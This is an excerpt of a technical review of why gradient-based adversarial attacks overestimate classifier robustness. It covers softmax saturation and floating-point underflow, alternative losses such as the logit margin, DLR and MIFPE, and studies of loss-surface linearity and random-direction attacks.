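| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 92.2 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| float32 | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| float64 | 36.7 | 744.4 |

The value 16.6 appears twice because 2⁻²⁴ is both half the gap above 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the smallest positive float16 number. Unlike float16, bfloat16 keeps the exponent range of a 32-bit number, but it has only eight significant binary digits, so it stores tiny probabilities well and probabilities near 1 badly. Its first threshold corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%, which ordinary classifiers often exceed. Software that runs a network in 16 bits can avoid most of this trouble by calculating the softmax in 32 bits.

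### What the sign step can and cannot rescue

FGSM and max-norm PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient does not in itself weaken these attacks. If every component is 10²⁰ times smaller than usual but still accurate, the attack takes exactly the same step.

If a gradient component is zero, its sign is also zero and that pixel value does not change. If rounding has removed the true class's term, the gradient is tiny and wrong, and taking its sign produces a full-sized, wrong step. Near the underflow threshold, the smaller components have become zero, so only some of the pixels change.

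An L2 attack is more fragile because it divides the gradient by its length. Calculating the length involves squaring each component, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything below about 4 × 10⁻²³ is zero. If the logit differences have slopes of about 1, the squares become zero at a margin near 52, half the usual underflow threshold. Some implementations add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻¹², the steps begin to shrink at a margin of about 28, even though the direction may still be accurate.

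### Defensive distillation, saturated units and quantized weights

Defensive distillation produced large logits as a side effect. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained one network with a softmax that divided the logits by a temperature T, then trained a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. They deployed the second network with T = 1. Training had scaled its logits to give sensible probabilities only after division by T, so removing the division multiplied every margin by T. With T = 50, for example, a margin of 2 during training becomes 100 in use.

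Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued in 2016 that defensive distillation does not make networks robust. Their 2017 attacks, which used the logits directly, found adversarial examples that earlier attacks on distilled networks had missed. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) describe the earlier failures as gradient masking caused by near-zero loss.

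Gradients can also vanish inside the network. In 2017, Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed protecting networks by training their units to operate in the flat parts of their activation functions. A sigmoid unit with an output of 0.9999 has a slope of only about 0.0001, and three such units in a row multiply the gradient by 10⁻¹². Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replied that attacks on these saturated networks failed because of numerical limits in the gradient calculation, and that attacks succeeded once they stabilised the calculation. Computing the loss from the logits does not fix this on its own, because the gradient still passes through the flat units.

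The weights of a quantized network can take only a few values. If they are all +1 or −1, a sum of 512 independent inputs of size 1 is typically about 23, whereas weights of size 1/√512 would give about 1. Without a further scaling step, such a network can easily produce extreme logits. Kartik Gupta and Thalaiyasingam Ajanthan reported that vanishing gradients made quantized networks falsely appear robust, and they used temperature scaling to restore the gradients without moving the decision boundary.

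### A model with margins in the thousands

The clearest case is a CIFAR-10 model that Matan Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 with a method for controlling a network's level sets, the surfaces on which its output is constant. For each test image, Yu and Xu plotted the difference between the model's two largest logits. Most differences were above the 32-bit underflow threshold, and the plot extends to about 25,000.

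Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale by running 100 iterations of PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.031 on 1,000 test images, dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every component of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Division alone lowered robust accuracy substantially without changing any of the model's decisions. Such a large divisor is useful because margins can be very large. A margin of 20,000 is still 200 after division by 100, but only 20 after division by 1,000.

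*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several losses on this model. Each PGD attack ran for 100 iterations, and AutoAttack ran for at least 4,900.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| PGD, difference of logits ratio | 45.10% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 40.15% |
| PGD, T-MIFPE | 40.12% |
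| PGD, logit margin | 40.07% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

The same attack lowered accuracy by 2.18 percentage points with cross-entropy and by 41.23 points with the logit-margin loss, almost as much as the much longer AutoAttack. GAMA-PGD, which compares softmax probabilities, left accuracy at 79.69%, so replacing cross-entropy does not help if the new loss also depends on saturated probabilities.

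Even one gradient step was effective once it used a suitable scale. Yu and Xu report that FGSM reduced accuracy to 79.83% with cross-entropy and to 49.76% with their MIFPE loss. (The table's caption names a different model, but the figures match those for Atzmon's model elsewhere in the paper.) Most of the adversarial examples on this model therefore did not require a complicated path across the loss surface, and the original attack missed them because it lacked a usable gradient.

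The model's MNIST counterpart shows that a better loss does not always give an accurate estimate of robustness. PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 99.35% on clean images to 99.28%. The logit-margin loss lowered it to 94.68% and MIFPE to 94.67%, but the best result from longer attacks was 90.85%, so correcting for saturation alone still overstated robustness by almost four points.

### Losses that keep the gradient at a usable size

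The logit-margin loss avoids saturation because its gradient contains no probabilities. Multiplying the logits by a constant still scales the loss and its gradient by the same factor, so, as Croce and Hein note, an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. In practice the factor would have to be enormous, because the gradient changes in proportion to the scale rather than exponentially.

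Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio removes the dependence on scale altogether. For a correctly classified input it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_r)/(z_y − z_s)

where r is the runner-up and s is the third-ranked class. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. The untargeted form requires at least three classes, and the targeted form, which also uses the fourth-largest logit, requires four.

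The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Write a for the numerator z_y − z_r and b for the denominator z_y − z_s. Then

∇DLR = [∇(z_r − z_y) − (a/b)∇(z_s − z_y)]/b

When the runner-up and the third class are almost tied, a/b is close to 1 and the expression in brackets is close to ∇(z_r − z_s). The attack step then mainly separates two incorrect classes and does little to lower the true class's logit. This may explain why the ratio did worse than the plain logit margin on Atzmon's model. Across 43 models, however, Croce and Hein used Auto-PGD and obtained an average robust accuracy of 48.53% with the ratio, 49.46% with the logit margin and 54.00% with cross-entropy. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ratio was slightly stronger than the logit margin on average.

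Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits separately for each input and at each iteration. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

L_MIFPE = L(Tz/Δ, y)

where Δ is the current difference between the two largest logits and T is about 1. The software treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates the loss. If T = 1, the margin after scaling is always 1 for a correctly classified input, whether it was 0.01 or 10,000 before. A two-class model then assigns the true class a probability of 73%, so its gradient is far from saturation. An attacker who divides the logits by a single temperature cannot achieve this for all inputs if their margins differ greatly.

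T-MIFPE replaces the fixed T with a value t* that depends on the logits. While the prediction is correct, Yu and colleagues choose the t that maximises

g(t) = (t/Δ)(1 − p_y)

with p_y calculated after scaling. For two classes, the maximum is at t = 1.28. For ten classes with nine equal competitors, it is at t = 2.10. Yu and colleagues derive a formula for t* by treating part of the derivative as linear in t, but the terms in that formula themselves depend on t. For two classes, it reads t = 1 + e^(−t), which still has to be solved by iteration.

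T-MIFPE improves very little on MIFPE in practice. The difference was 0.03 points on Atzmon's model, and T-MIFPE was slightly weaker on two ImageNet models. This is unsurprising, because both losses keep the scaled margin near 1, and g(t) is fairly flat around its maximum.

### Saturation without a deliberate defence

Ordinary training can also produce near-zero losses. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, and many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive loss that a standard softmax calculation can return is about 10⁻⁷, so these losses were probably exactly zero. The gradient can still be nonzero when the loss is zero, because the coefficients of the incorrect classes remain nonzero up to much larger margins.

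Their preferred remedy was to target the second most likely class t and lower its loss, −log p_t. The attack then moves along ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j. When p_y is close to 1, this is nearly ∇z_t − ∇z_y, the gradient the logit-margin loss would give. An attacker can therefore avoid saturation by changing the label passed to an ordinary cross-entropy function.

Lee and Chandrakasan applied this remedy only to images on which the original attack had failed. At a max-norm budget of 4/255, it reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. The PGD comparison is fairer because they gave the original attack extra random starts to match the total number of attempts. FGSM has no random starts, so some of its improvement may come from trying a second direction.

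Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the problem. For the small network, the remedy lowered measured accuracy by 8.71 points under FGSM and 0.87 under PGD without weight decay, and by 4.48 and 0.19 points with it. The smaller reductions are consistent with large weights having inflated the logits, although weight decay can also change the decision boundary.

Text classifiers offer a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change a trained model's confidence without changing any of its decisions. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. They attacked it with programs that replace words or characters, using the model's probabilities to guide the search. They recalibrated an overconfident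 model by choosing a single temperature that made its probabilities fit the labels of a validation set. They then attacked the recalibrated copy and tested the resulting texts on the original model.

| Attack | Normal confidence | Overconfident | Overconfident, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
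| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

The normal and overconfident models make the same decision on every text, so the increases in accuracy under attack cannot be real robustness. Recalibration removed almost all of these increases. These attacks replace words instead of taking small gradient steps through pixel space, but they have a similar problem when a replacement barely changes the reported probability.

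Very low confidence can also hide the signal. Raina and colleagues created a second version of the model whose average confidence in its predicted class was 50.00007%. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 differ by 6 × 10⁻⁸, so this average is about twelve representable steps from an even split. The DeepWordBug attack reduced this version's accuracy to 32.18%, compared with 20.11% for the normal model. Ordinary recalibration hardly strengthened the attack, but searching for the temperature that made it strongest reduced the accuracy to 21.98%.

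One adversarial training method also produced overconfidence by accident, raising average confidence from 97.08% to 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that normalised the gradients used to update the weights. The resulting model's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, but only 18.36% after recalibration. Training at a temperature of 200 improved robustness even after recalibration, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% for a model trained without adversarial examples. High-temperature training can therefore change more than the scale of the logits, although these attacks give only an upper bound on the model's robustness.

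### Whether rounding is the root cause

Yu and Xu argue that floating-point error, not only at saturation but also from ordinary rounding at moderate margins, is a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. In support, they calculated the relative error of a half-precision gradient at different values of T and found that it followed a similar pattern to the attack's failures. MIFPE also outperformed cross-entropy on every model in their main comparison. They acknowledge that floating-point error is not the only cause of failed attacks.

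Underflow cannot explain all of the improvement. In one model, trained with hypersphere embedding, the two largest logits differed by less than 1, so the cross-entropy coefficients were well within the range that 32-bit numbers store accurately. MIFPE still reduced the model's accuracy to 53.85%, compared with 61.43% for PGD with cross-entropy.

Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives to each incorrect class, and this effect does not depend on numerical precision. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 0.5 and eight other classes by 1. With cross-entropy, the runner-up gets only 17% of the weight on the incorrect classes. After the logits are multiplied by 10, it gets 95%. At very small scales, the attack lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of all the others, while at large scales it mainly targets the runner-up. MIFPE lies between these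 extremes.

Either extreme can waste part of the budget. An attack that spreads its weight may raise several incorrect logits without raising any of them above the correct one, while an attack that uses only the runner-up may miss a third class that would have been easier to reach. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method, Yu and Xu measured an accuracy under attack of 55.21% with cross-entropy, 53.94% with the logit margin and 53.22% with MIFPE. The advantage of intermediate weights would explain this order even if there were no rounding error.

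GAIRAT, an adversarial training method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, provides further evidence for this explanation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits of a GAIRAT model by 10 before the softmax, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. They attributed the drop to restored gradients and cited Croce and Hein's experiment on Atzmon's model. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and multiplying them moves a model closer to saturation. A change in the weights of the competing classes fits the result better, particularly if the GAIRAT model's margins were small.

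Hitaj and colleagues also applied the factor of 10 to two models trained with other methods. Accuracy under attack rose from 46.73% to 52.61% on a standard adversarially trained model and from 46.79% to 68.63% on one trained with friendly adversarial training. For both models, the strongest attack they tested used the original logits. A tester who tries only one scale, or only divides the logits, could therefore miss the strongest attack.

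The theoretical argument for rounding has a weakness in its error bound. Yu and colleagues divide a fixed error, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, by the size of the gradient term and conclude that the relative error grows as the term shrinks. But 2⁻²³ describes the spacing of floating-point numbers relative to their size, except among the very smallest ones. By their bound, a gradient term of 10⁻¹⁰ could have a relative error of more than 1,000, but storing 10⁻¹⁰ as a 32-bit number changes it by less than one part in ten million.

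The subtraction p_y − 1 has a fixed error because p_y is close to 1 and its rounding error remains even when the difference is tiny. The bound therefore describes the true class's coefficient reasonably well as the margin approaches 17, but not the coefficients of the incorrect classes, which keep their relative accuracy at much larger margins.

A relative error in the gradient's size also need not change its direction. In Yu and Xu's two-class example, the exact gradient is a single positive coefficient times ∇(z_r − z_y). A 10% error in that coefficient changes every component by 10% and leaves every sign the same. Rounding can spoil the attack only if it affects the components differently or removes one of the terms.

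Yu and Xu also suggest that rounding stops attacks near the decision boundary. On some images, they found that cross-entropy quickly reduced the margin almost to zero and then stalled, while MIFPE crossed the boundary. Their calculation shows that the relative error rises as T approaches zero, but itholds the unscaled margin fixed while the multiplier T/Δ shrinks. In an ordinary cross-entropy attack, the multiplier is always 1. As the margin approaches zero in a two-class model, the wrong class's probability rises to 50%, so numerical accuracy should be good. With more classes, the attack may instead have stalled because it was using its steps on classes that were further behind.

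Yu and Xu tested the rounding hypothesis directly by running the same attack on the TRADES model at higher precision. Ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. When they fixed the scaled margin T, the curves of accuracy against T had similar shapes in all three formats, but the attack collapsed at a different T in each. Yu and Xu concluded that higher precision is not a practical solution. The result is also strong evidence against rounding as the cause of the remaining failures on this model, because 64-bit arithmetic reduces rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million compared with 32-bit. Underflow explains where each curve collapses, and a change in class weights can explain their shared shape.

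Neither Yu and Xu nor Yu and colleagues report a 64-bit run on Atzmon's model. Such a run could easily mislead, because at a margin of 5,000 the gradient underflows in 64-bit arithmetic too. An unchanged result would rule out saturation only if the margins were below about 37, where even the true class's coefficient does not round to zero. For larger margins, dividing the logits or attacking them directly is the better control.

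## Measurements of confidence along the gradient direction

Researchers can see where a gradient step goes wrong by measuring the classifier's output along the whole line, not only at the end point. They compute the input gradient g once, at the clean image, and fix the direction s = sign(g), then record the logits and the confidence at x + εs as they increase ε. This sweep requires one backward pass, plus one forward pass for each value of ε. In some sweeps, the logits changed almost linearly with ε and crossed where the gradient predicts. In others, the classifier stayed correct and confident on some images at about ten times the usual perturbation budget.

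The logits are more informative than the confidence. If the logit margin falls from 30 to 20, a two-class model's confidence changes by only about two parts in a billion. A plot of confidence then looks flat, even though the attack is a third of the way to the boundary.

A sweep can also catch errors at intermediate values of ε, which a single full-budget step would overshoot.

### Logits that change almost linearly

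Goodfellow and colleagues traced the ten logits of a normally trained maxout network for one MNIST image of a 4, at both positive and negative ε. The logits were visibly piecewise linear in ε. Wrong predictions were stable over a wide range of ε, and the network's predictions became extreme at large values. They concluded that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches of the line rather than small pockets. In their account, almost any sufficiently large ε will produce an adversarial example as long as the direction has a positive dot product with the gradient.

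One digit cannot show how often this happens. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested the linear prediction on every MNIST test image. They stepped along the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, instead of its sign. For each wrong class j, the linear prediction of the step at which j overtakes the true class is

ε_j = (true class's lead over j) / (rate at which that lead shrinks)

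and the smallest ε_j is the predicted size of the adversarial perturbation. For images that needed only a small step, the predicted and measured sizes agreed closely. The agreement was looser for images that needed a larger one.

Cubuk and colleagues used the same idea to explain how FGSM's success grows with ε. If the logits are linear, the attack succeeds on images whose margin is smaller than the amount by which the step can reduce it. The distribution of margins is roughly flat near zero, so the number of such images should grow in proportion to ε. In experiments across many networks and datasets, success grew as a power of ε with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its L2 version and PGD.

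However, this regularity holds only for very small steps. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it held below ε = 0.2, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 is 40 times larger, and saving the image with ordinary 8-bit pixels would round away a change of 0.2. At larger ε, the error rate levelled off. A linear classifier has no such plateau, because a large enough step changes its decision on every image.

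More recent evidence for near-linearity at useful distances comes from a method for choosing attack targets. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) estimated the distance to each wrong class by dividing the true class's lead over it by the length of the gradient of that lead. A class that trails by 4 with a gradient of length 8 has an estimated distance of 0.5, so it is a better target than a class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 2, which has an estimated distance of 1. They ranked 100 candidate classes this way, using gradients at the clean image only, and ran a targeted Auto-PGD attack on the best nine.

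On robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, this attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on several more. For two of the additional images, the successful target classes ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit. Gradients at the clean image would be a poor guide to the best target if the surface changed completely between the image and its adversarial examples, so these results suggest that it doesn't. Melamed and colleagues also report that linear approximations predicted the logits well along both random and adversarial steps. But they ran the attack on models trained to be robust, so its success is weaker evidence about ordinary models.

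### Exact measurements along the line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* calculates a network's linear pieces along a line exactly, so it catches short bends that a sweep with a finite number of steps can miss. On normally trained networks, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur found that the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of distance as a random line for MNIST, and 1.78 times as many for CIFAR-10.

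Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each later piece. The average difference, weighted by the length of the pieces, was more than 250%. The inequality of Bubeck and colleagues does not guarantee that a step works when the gradient changes this much. The steps still worked in this experiment, since every line ended at an image that the network classified differently.

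Two effects may explain this. First, most of the change in the gradient may be perpendicular to the line. Suppose the margin's gradient has length 1 and later gains a perpendicular component of length 2.5. The gradient has then changed by 250%, but the margin still falls at the same rate along the line.

Second, FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, whose length depends on the softmax. If the confidence of a two-class model falls from 95% to 50%, the loss gradient becomes ten times longer even if the logits are perfectly linear. The 250% figure is therefore compatible with the nearly straight logits of the MNIST digit, but it makes a nearly constant gradient vector unlikely.

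### Images that stay correctly classified

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, give two examples where the linear account fails. They applied FGSM to two images with ε = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The classifiers labelled both images correctly every time, and their confidence was still above 90% at ε = 0.3, where the noise had badly distorted the images. For one image, a frog, confidence in the correct label was higher at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 than at 0.05.

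These images are less unusual than they may seem. Luo and colleagues also ran FGSM on all the images that four networks classified correctly. The values are success rates, and ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | ε = 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.82% | 14.86% | 44.63% | 73.42% | 81.26% |
| SVHN | 72.32% | 82.87% | 90.04% | 92.04% | 92.04% |
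| CIFAR-10 | 85.17% | 88.86% | 89.37% | 89.54% | 89.89% |
| ImageNet-10 | 85.62% | 85.40% | 80.61% | 82.35% | 83.44% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing ε from 0.05 to 0.3 raised the attack's success rate by only one percentage point, and the attack still failed on about one image in ten at ε = 0.3. This is the plateau that Cubuk and colleagues described. The frog image probably comes from this dataset and was almost certainly not robust. The basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD started from the clean image, succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1.

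On ImageNet-10, FGSM's success rate fell by 5.01 points when ε rose from 0.03 to 0.1. At least that share of the images was therefore misclassified after the smaller step but classified correctly after the larger step in the same direction. The percentages all fit a test set of 459 images, so this share is at least 23 images. FGSM with ε = 0.1 failed on 89 images, so the smaller step would have succeeded on at least a quarter of them.

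A similar reversal appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested attacks on classifiers for voting. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced one network's robust accuracy to 0 at ε = 64/255, but only to 45.3% at ε = 255/255. The second figure overestimates robustness, because the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. With the difference of logits ratio as the loss, the same attack grew steadily stronger with ε on every model, which suggests that the cross-entropy gradient caused the reversal. Auto-PGD recomputes its gradient at every step, so this experiment does not follow a fixed direction.

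*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports an FGSM sweep in which the accuracy of the RS-NN model stayed consistent at higher ε, and describes this as circumventing the attack. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network above also had nearly constant accuracy from ε = 0.05 onwards, and an iterated attack broke it completely. A flat FGSM curve shows that longer steps along the gradient sign barely reduce accuracy further, which can happen whether or not the model is robust. Neither of the 2025 works tracks the logits of individual images along a fixed line.

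### The random directional attack

Luo and colleagues concluded from the frog that an effective direction may lie far from the gradient, and designed an attack to search for one. It still takes a single step of the form x + ε · sign(v), but v need not be the gradient. The search for v is a hill climb:

1. Start with v equal to the input gradient and measure the confidence in the true class after the step.
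2. Create 360 variants of v. Each variant rotates ten randomly chosen components of v, in five pairs, by a different whole number of degrees.
3. Try the variants in random order and accept the first one that changes the label or lowers the confidence in the true class.
4. Repeat until the label changes or none of the 360 variants helps.

After computing the first gradient, the search needs only the network's output probabilities. The table compares it with two gradient attacks at ε = 0.1 and lists the mean angle between the final v and the gradient.

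| Dataset | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Random directional attack | Mean angle | Images behind the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44.63% | 92.21% | 96.21% | 79.8° | 52% |
| SVHN | 90.04% | 99.99% | 100% | 31.0° | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.37% | 100% | 100% | 20.2° | 11% |
| ImageNet-10 | 80.61% | 100% | 99.56% | 61.0° | 19% |

The mean angles cover only the images on which FGSM failed and the random directional attack succeeded. The last column gives their estimated share, based on the difference between the two success rates. Luo and colleagues found that the angles were mostly very small for images on which FGSM succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the gradient direction was enough to fool the classifier on 89% of the images, and the mean of 20.2 degrees covers only images among the remaining 11%.

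The search improves on a single gradient step. On MNIST it more than doubled FGSM's success rate, which proves that adversarial examples existed for most of the images on which FGSM failed. But the basic iterative method, which follows the gradient again after each small step, found almost as many adversarial examples as the search on MNIST, and at least as many on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. So the gradient was still useful on most of these images, as long as the attacker recomputed it.

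The angles do not show how far the nearest effective direction is from the gradient, because the search stops at the first success and may miss an effective direction closer to the gradient. Some of the ImageNet-10 images in the average needed no new direction, because FGSM had already fooled the network with the smaller step of 0.03.

The number of search iterations alone can explain the CIFAR-10 angles. Rotating a pair of components by a random angle removes, on average, all of their overlap with the original gradient, so after n random rotations of ten components out of 3,072, the expected cosine is (1 − 10/3,072)ⁿ. For the average iteration counts that Luo and colleagues report, this gives angles of about 37, 25, 23 and 22 degrees at ε = 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, compared with reported means of 31, 24, 20 and 18 degrees. A search that rotated components at random would have moved about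 as far from the gradient, regardless of where the adversarial examples were.

The same formula does not fit the other datasets. On ImageNet-10 at ε = 0.1, it gives 13 degrees instead of 61. On MNIST, the reported mean rises from 65 to 85 degrees between ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.2, although the average search shortens from 220 iterations to 41.

The largest angle is exactly 90.00 degrees at every ε on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet-10, but never on CIFAR-10. This could be a numerical artefact. If a gradient is so small that the squares of its components round to zero, some programs return a cosine of zero, which means 90 degrees, even though the attack can still use the gradient's signs. Alternatively, the accepted rotations may have strongly favoured the few pixels with the largest gradients. Listing the gradient lengths next to the angles would distinguish these explanations.

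The attack uses only the signs of v, so the angle between v and the gradient is not the angle between the two perturbations. Each accepted rotation can change at most ten signs. The ImageNet-10 searches took 403 iterations on average, so on average they changed at most 4,030 of 150,528 signs, or 2.7%. Unless many gradient components were zero, the average successful perturbation matched the failed FGSM perturbation in at least 97% of its pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a match of at least 92%.

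On MNIST, the search may have moved far from its starting point, because it rotated each component more than once on average at ε = 0.1. It was also insensitive to where it started, and still succeeded on 95.85% of the images when Luo and colleagues started it from a different network's gradient. This suggests that at ε = 0.1 adversarial directions are common enough for a search to find one from many starting points.

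The gradient would still matter at an angle of 80 degrees. The cosine of 80 degrees is 0.17, about five times the typical size of the cosine between two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions. In the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, a large enough step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the gradient works. The frog is stronger evidence against that account than the angles are, because even a very large step along the sign of the gradient failed.

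### Separating curvature from rounding

At least two explanations could account for the frog's confidence curve. The gradient may have been correct at the clean image while the surface curved upwards further along, as in the quadratic example where confidence fell to 60% and then rose to 98%. Or the classifier may have been so confident in the clean image that rounding made the gradient inaccurate and the step went in the wrong direction from the start. Luo and colleagues give confidences for the two images but no logits or gradient norms, so their results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

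The shape of the curve can help distinguish a bend in the surface from an error in the gradient direction. If the frog's confidence was lower at ε = 0.05 than on the clean image, the margin probably fell and then rose again. Linear logits do not produce this pattern in a two-class model, so the surface would have to bend somewhere along the line, whether or not rounding also affected the direction. With ten classes, the confidence can dip slightly even if all the logits are linear, because different wrong classes gain and lose probability. If the confidence was already higher at 0.05 than on the clean image, linear logits and a wrong direction would explain the rise as well as a bend would.

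The researcher should first measure the logit margin on the clean image. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounding is unlikely to be the cause of the attack's failure if this margin is below about 10, and likely to be if it is above about 17. The researcher should then compute a second direction from the logit margin and compare its signs with those of the first. If the signs differ on many pixels and a sweep along the second direction crosses the decision boundary, the original gradient caused the failure. If the signs mostly agree and the margin falls before it rises, curvature is the better explanation.

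Small steps along the second direction can confirm that it is right. The gradient gives the expected rate at which the margin falls, and two forward passes at nearby points give the actual rate. A large difference between the two suggests an error in the gradient calculation, perhaps inside the network. If the rates agree close to the image but differ further away, that suggests curvature.

The sweep should also use smaller values of ε. The smallest nonzero ε in the frog example, 0.05, is about 13 brightness steps, more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8, so the network may have misclassified the frog at an ε below 0.05. Testing every whole brightness step up to 0.3 would take only 77 forward passes. It would also help to record how many pixels have reached 0 or 1, because clipping changes the direction of the line.

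Recording the gradient's length at every point is also useful. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this for images that had already crossed the boundary. When Carlini and Wagner's attack required a larger lead for the wrong class, the network became more confident in that class and the gradient became smaller, although average confidence peaked at a required lead of about 1,000, not at the largest one tested. High confidence can therefore stall a gradient search on either side of the boundary.

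### Random and low-dimensional directions

The gradient would hardly matter if almost any direction led to an adversarial example. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested whether this was the case using random noise. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of classes and used a gradient-based attack to find a small adversarial perturbation for each image. For every image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the adversarial one. The table gives the median share of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 caused an error.

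| Test images | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |

The gradient attack succeeded on 89.96% of the CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many dimensions, random perturbations of up to ten times the adversarial length fooled one standard network on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images and another on 1.4%. A network that withstands thousands of large random perturbations can still be easy to fool with a small adversarial one.

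Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of random noise crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. In 3,072 dimensions, the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary is typically only about 1/55 of the noise's length, as with random signs against a linear classifier. If the noise is ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, a normal approximation gives about a 0.003% chance that at least one of 2,000 samples crosses it. The measured figure for CIFAR-10 was 40.57%. Either the boundary bends towards the image in some directions, or the attack often missed the nearest point on it. A true distance of about 0.6 times the one the attack found would explain the result for a typical image.

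Effective directions can also be concentrated in a small subspace. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, calculated seven directions for each 784-pixel MNIST image without differentiating with respect to the input. Their network has seven ReLU layers after they rewrote its pooling steps as ReLUs. For each layer, they subtracted the layer's values before the ReLU from those after it, then multiplied the difference by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and all earlier ones to get a vector in pixel space.

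Steps along these seven directions succeeded more often than random steps but less often than a full search. Johnson and Rim limited AutoAttack to perturbations with at most 10% of the image's Euclidean length, and it succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Steps along the seven directions succeeded on only 7.79%, even though they could be three times as long. Random vectors of the same lengths as these steps succeeded on 1.88%.

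Removing the seven directions from AutoAttack's perturbations lowered its success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it only to 25.42%. Johnson and Rim conclude that much of each adversarial perturbation lies in the subspace spanned by the seven directions.

However, removing part of a perturbation also shortens it, and their formula does not restore the original length. The shorter perturbation may fail for that reason alone, since AutoAttack's own success rate was only 11.08% when they cut its budget by a quarter. If the seven directions contained 44% of a perturbation's squared length, removing them would shorten it by a quarter, which might account for most of the drop. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace does not control for this, because it contains only about 0.9% of the squared length on average. Rescaling the remaining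 perturbation to the original length would show whether the other 777 dimensions are also enough to fool the network.

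## Maps and curvature measurements of the loss surface

A plot of the loss along one line leaves out nearby directions, so researchers add a second direction and plot the loss over a flat slice of the input space. They also measure curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. On some networks, they found sharp bends right next to the image or many small ripples, and a better gradient estimate or a longer attack often succeeded against these networks. On others, the attack still failed even though the surface was smooth.

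### How to draw a map

To draw a map, a researcher chooses two directions u and v in pixel space and computes the loss L(x + au + bv) on a grid of values of a and b. The first direction is usually one that an attack would take, such as the sign of the input gradient. The second is often random or at right angles to the first. A grid with one point per whole brightness step from −8 to 8 in each direction takes 289 forward passes.

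Most maps look nearly flat along a random direction, even if the network is easy to fool, because a perturbation with random signs changes the output far less than one whose signs match the gradient's.

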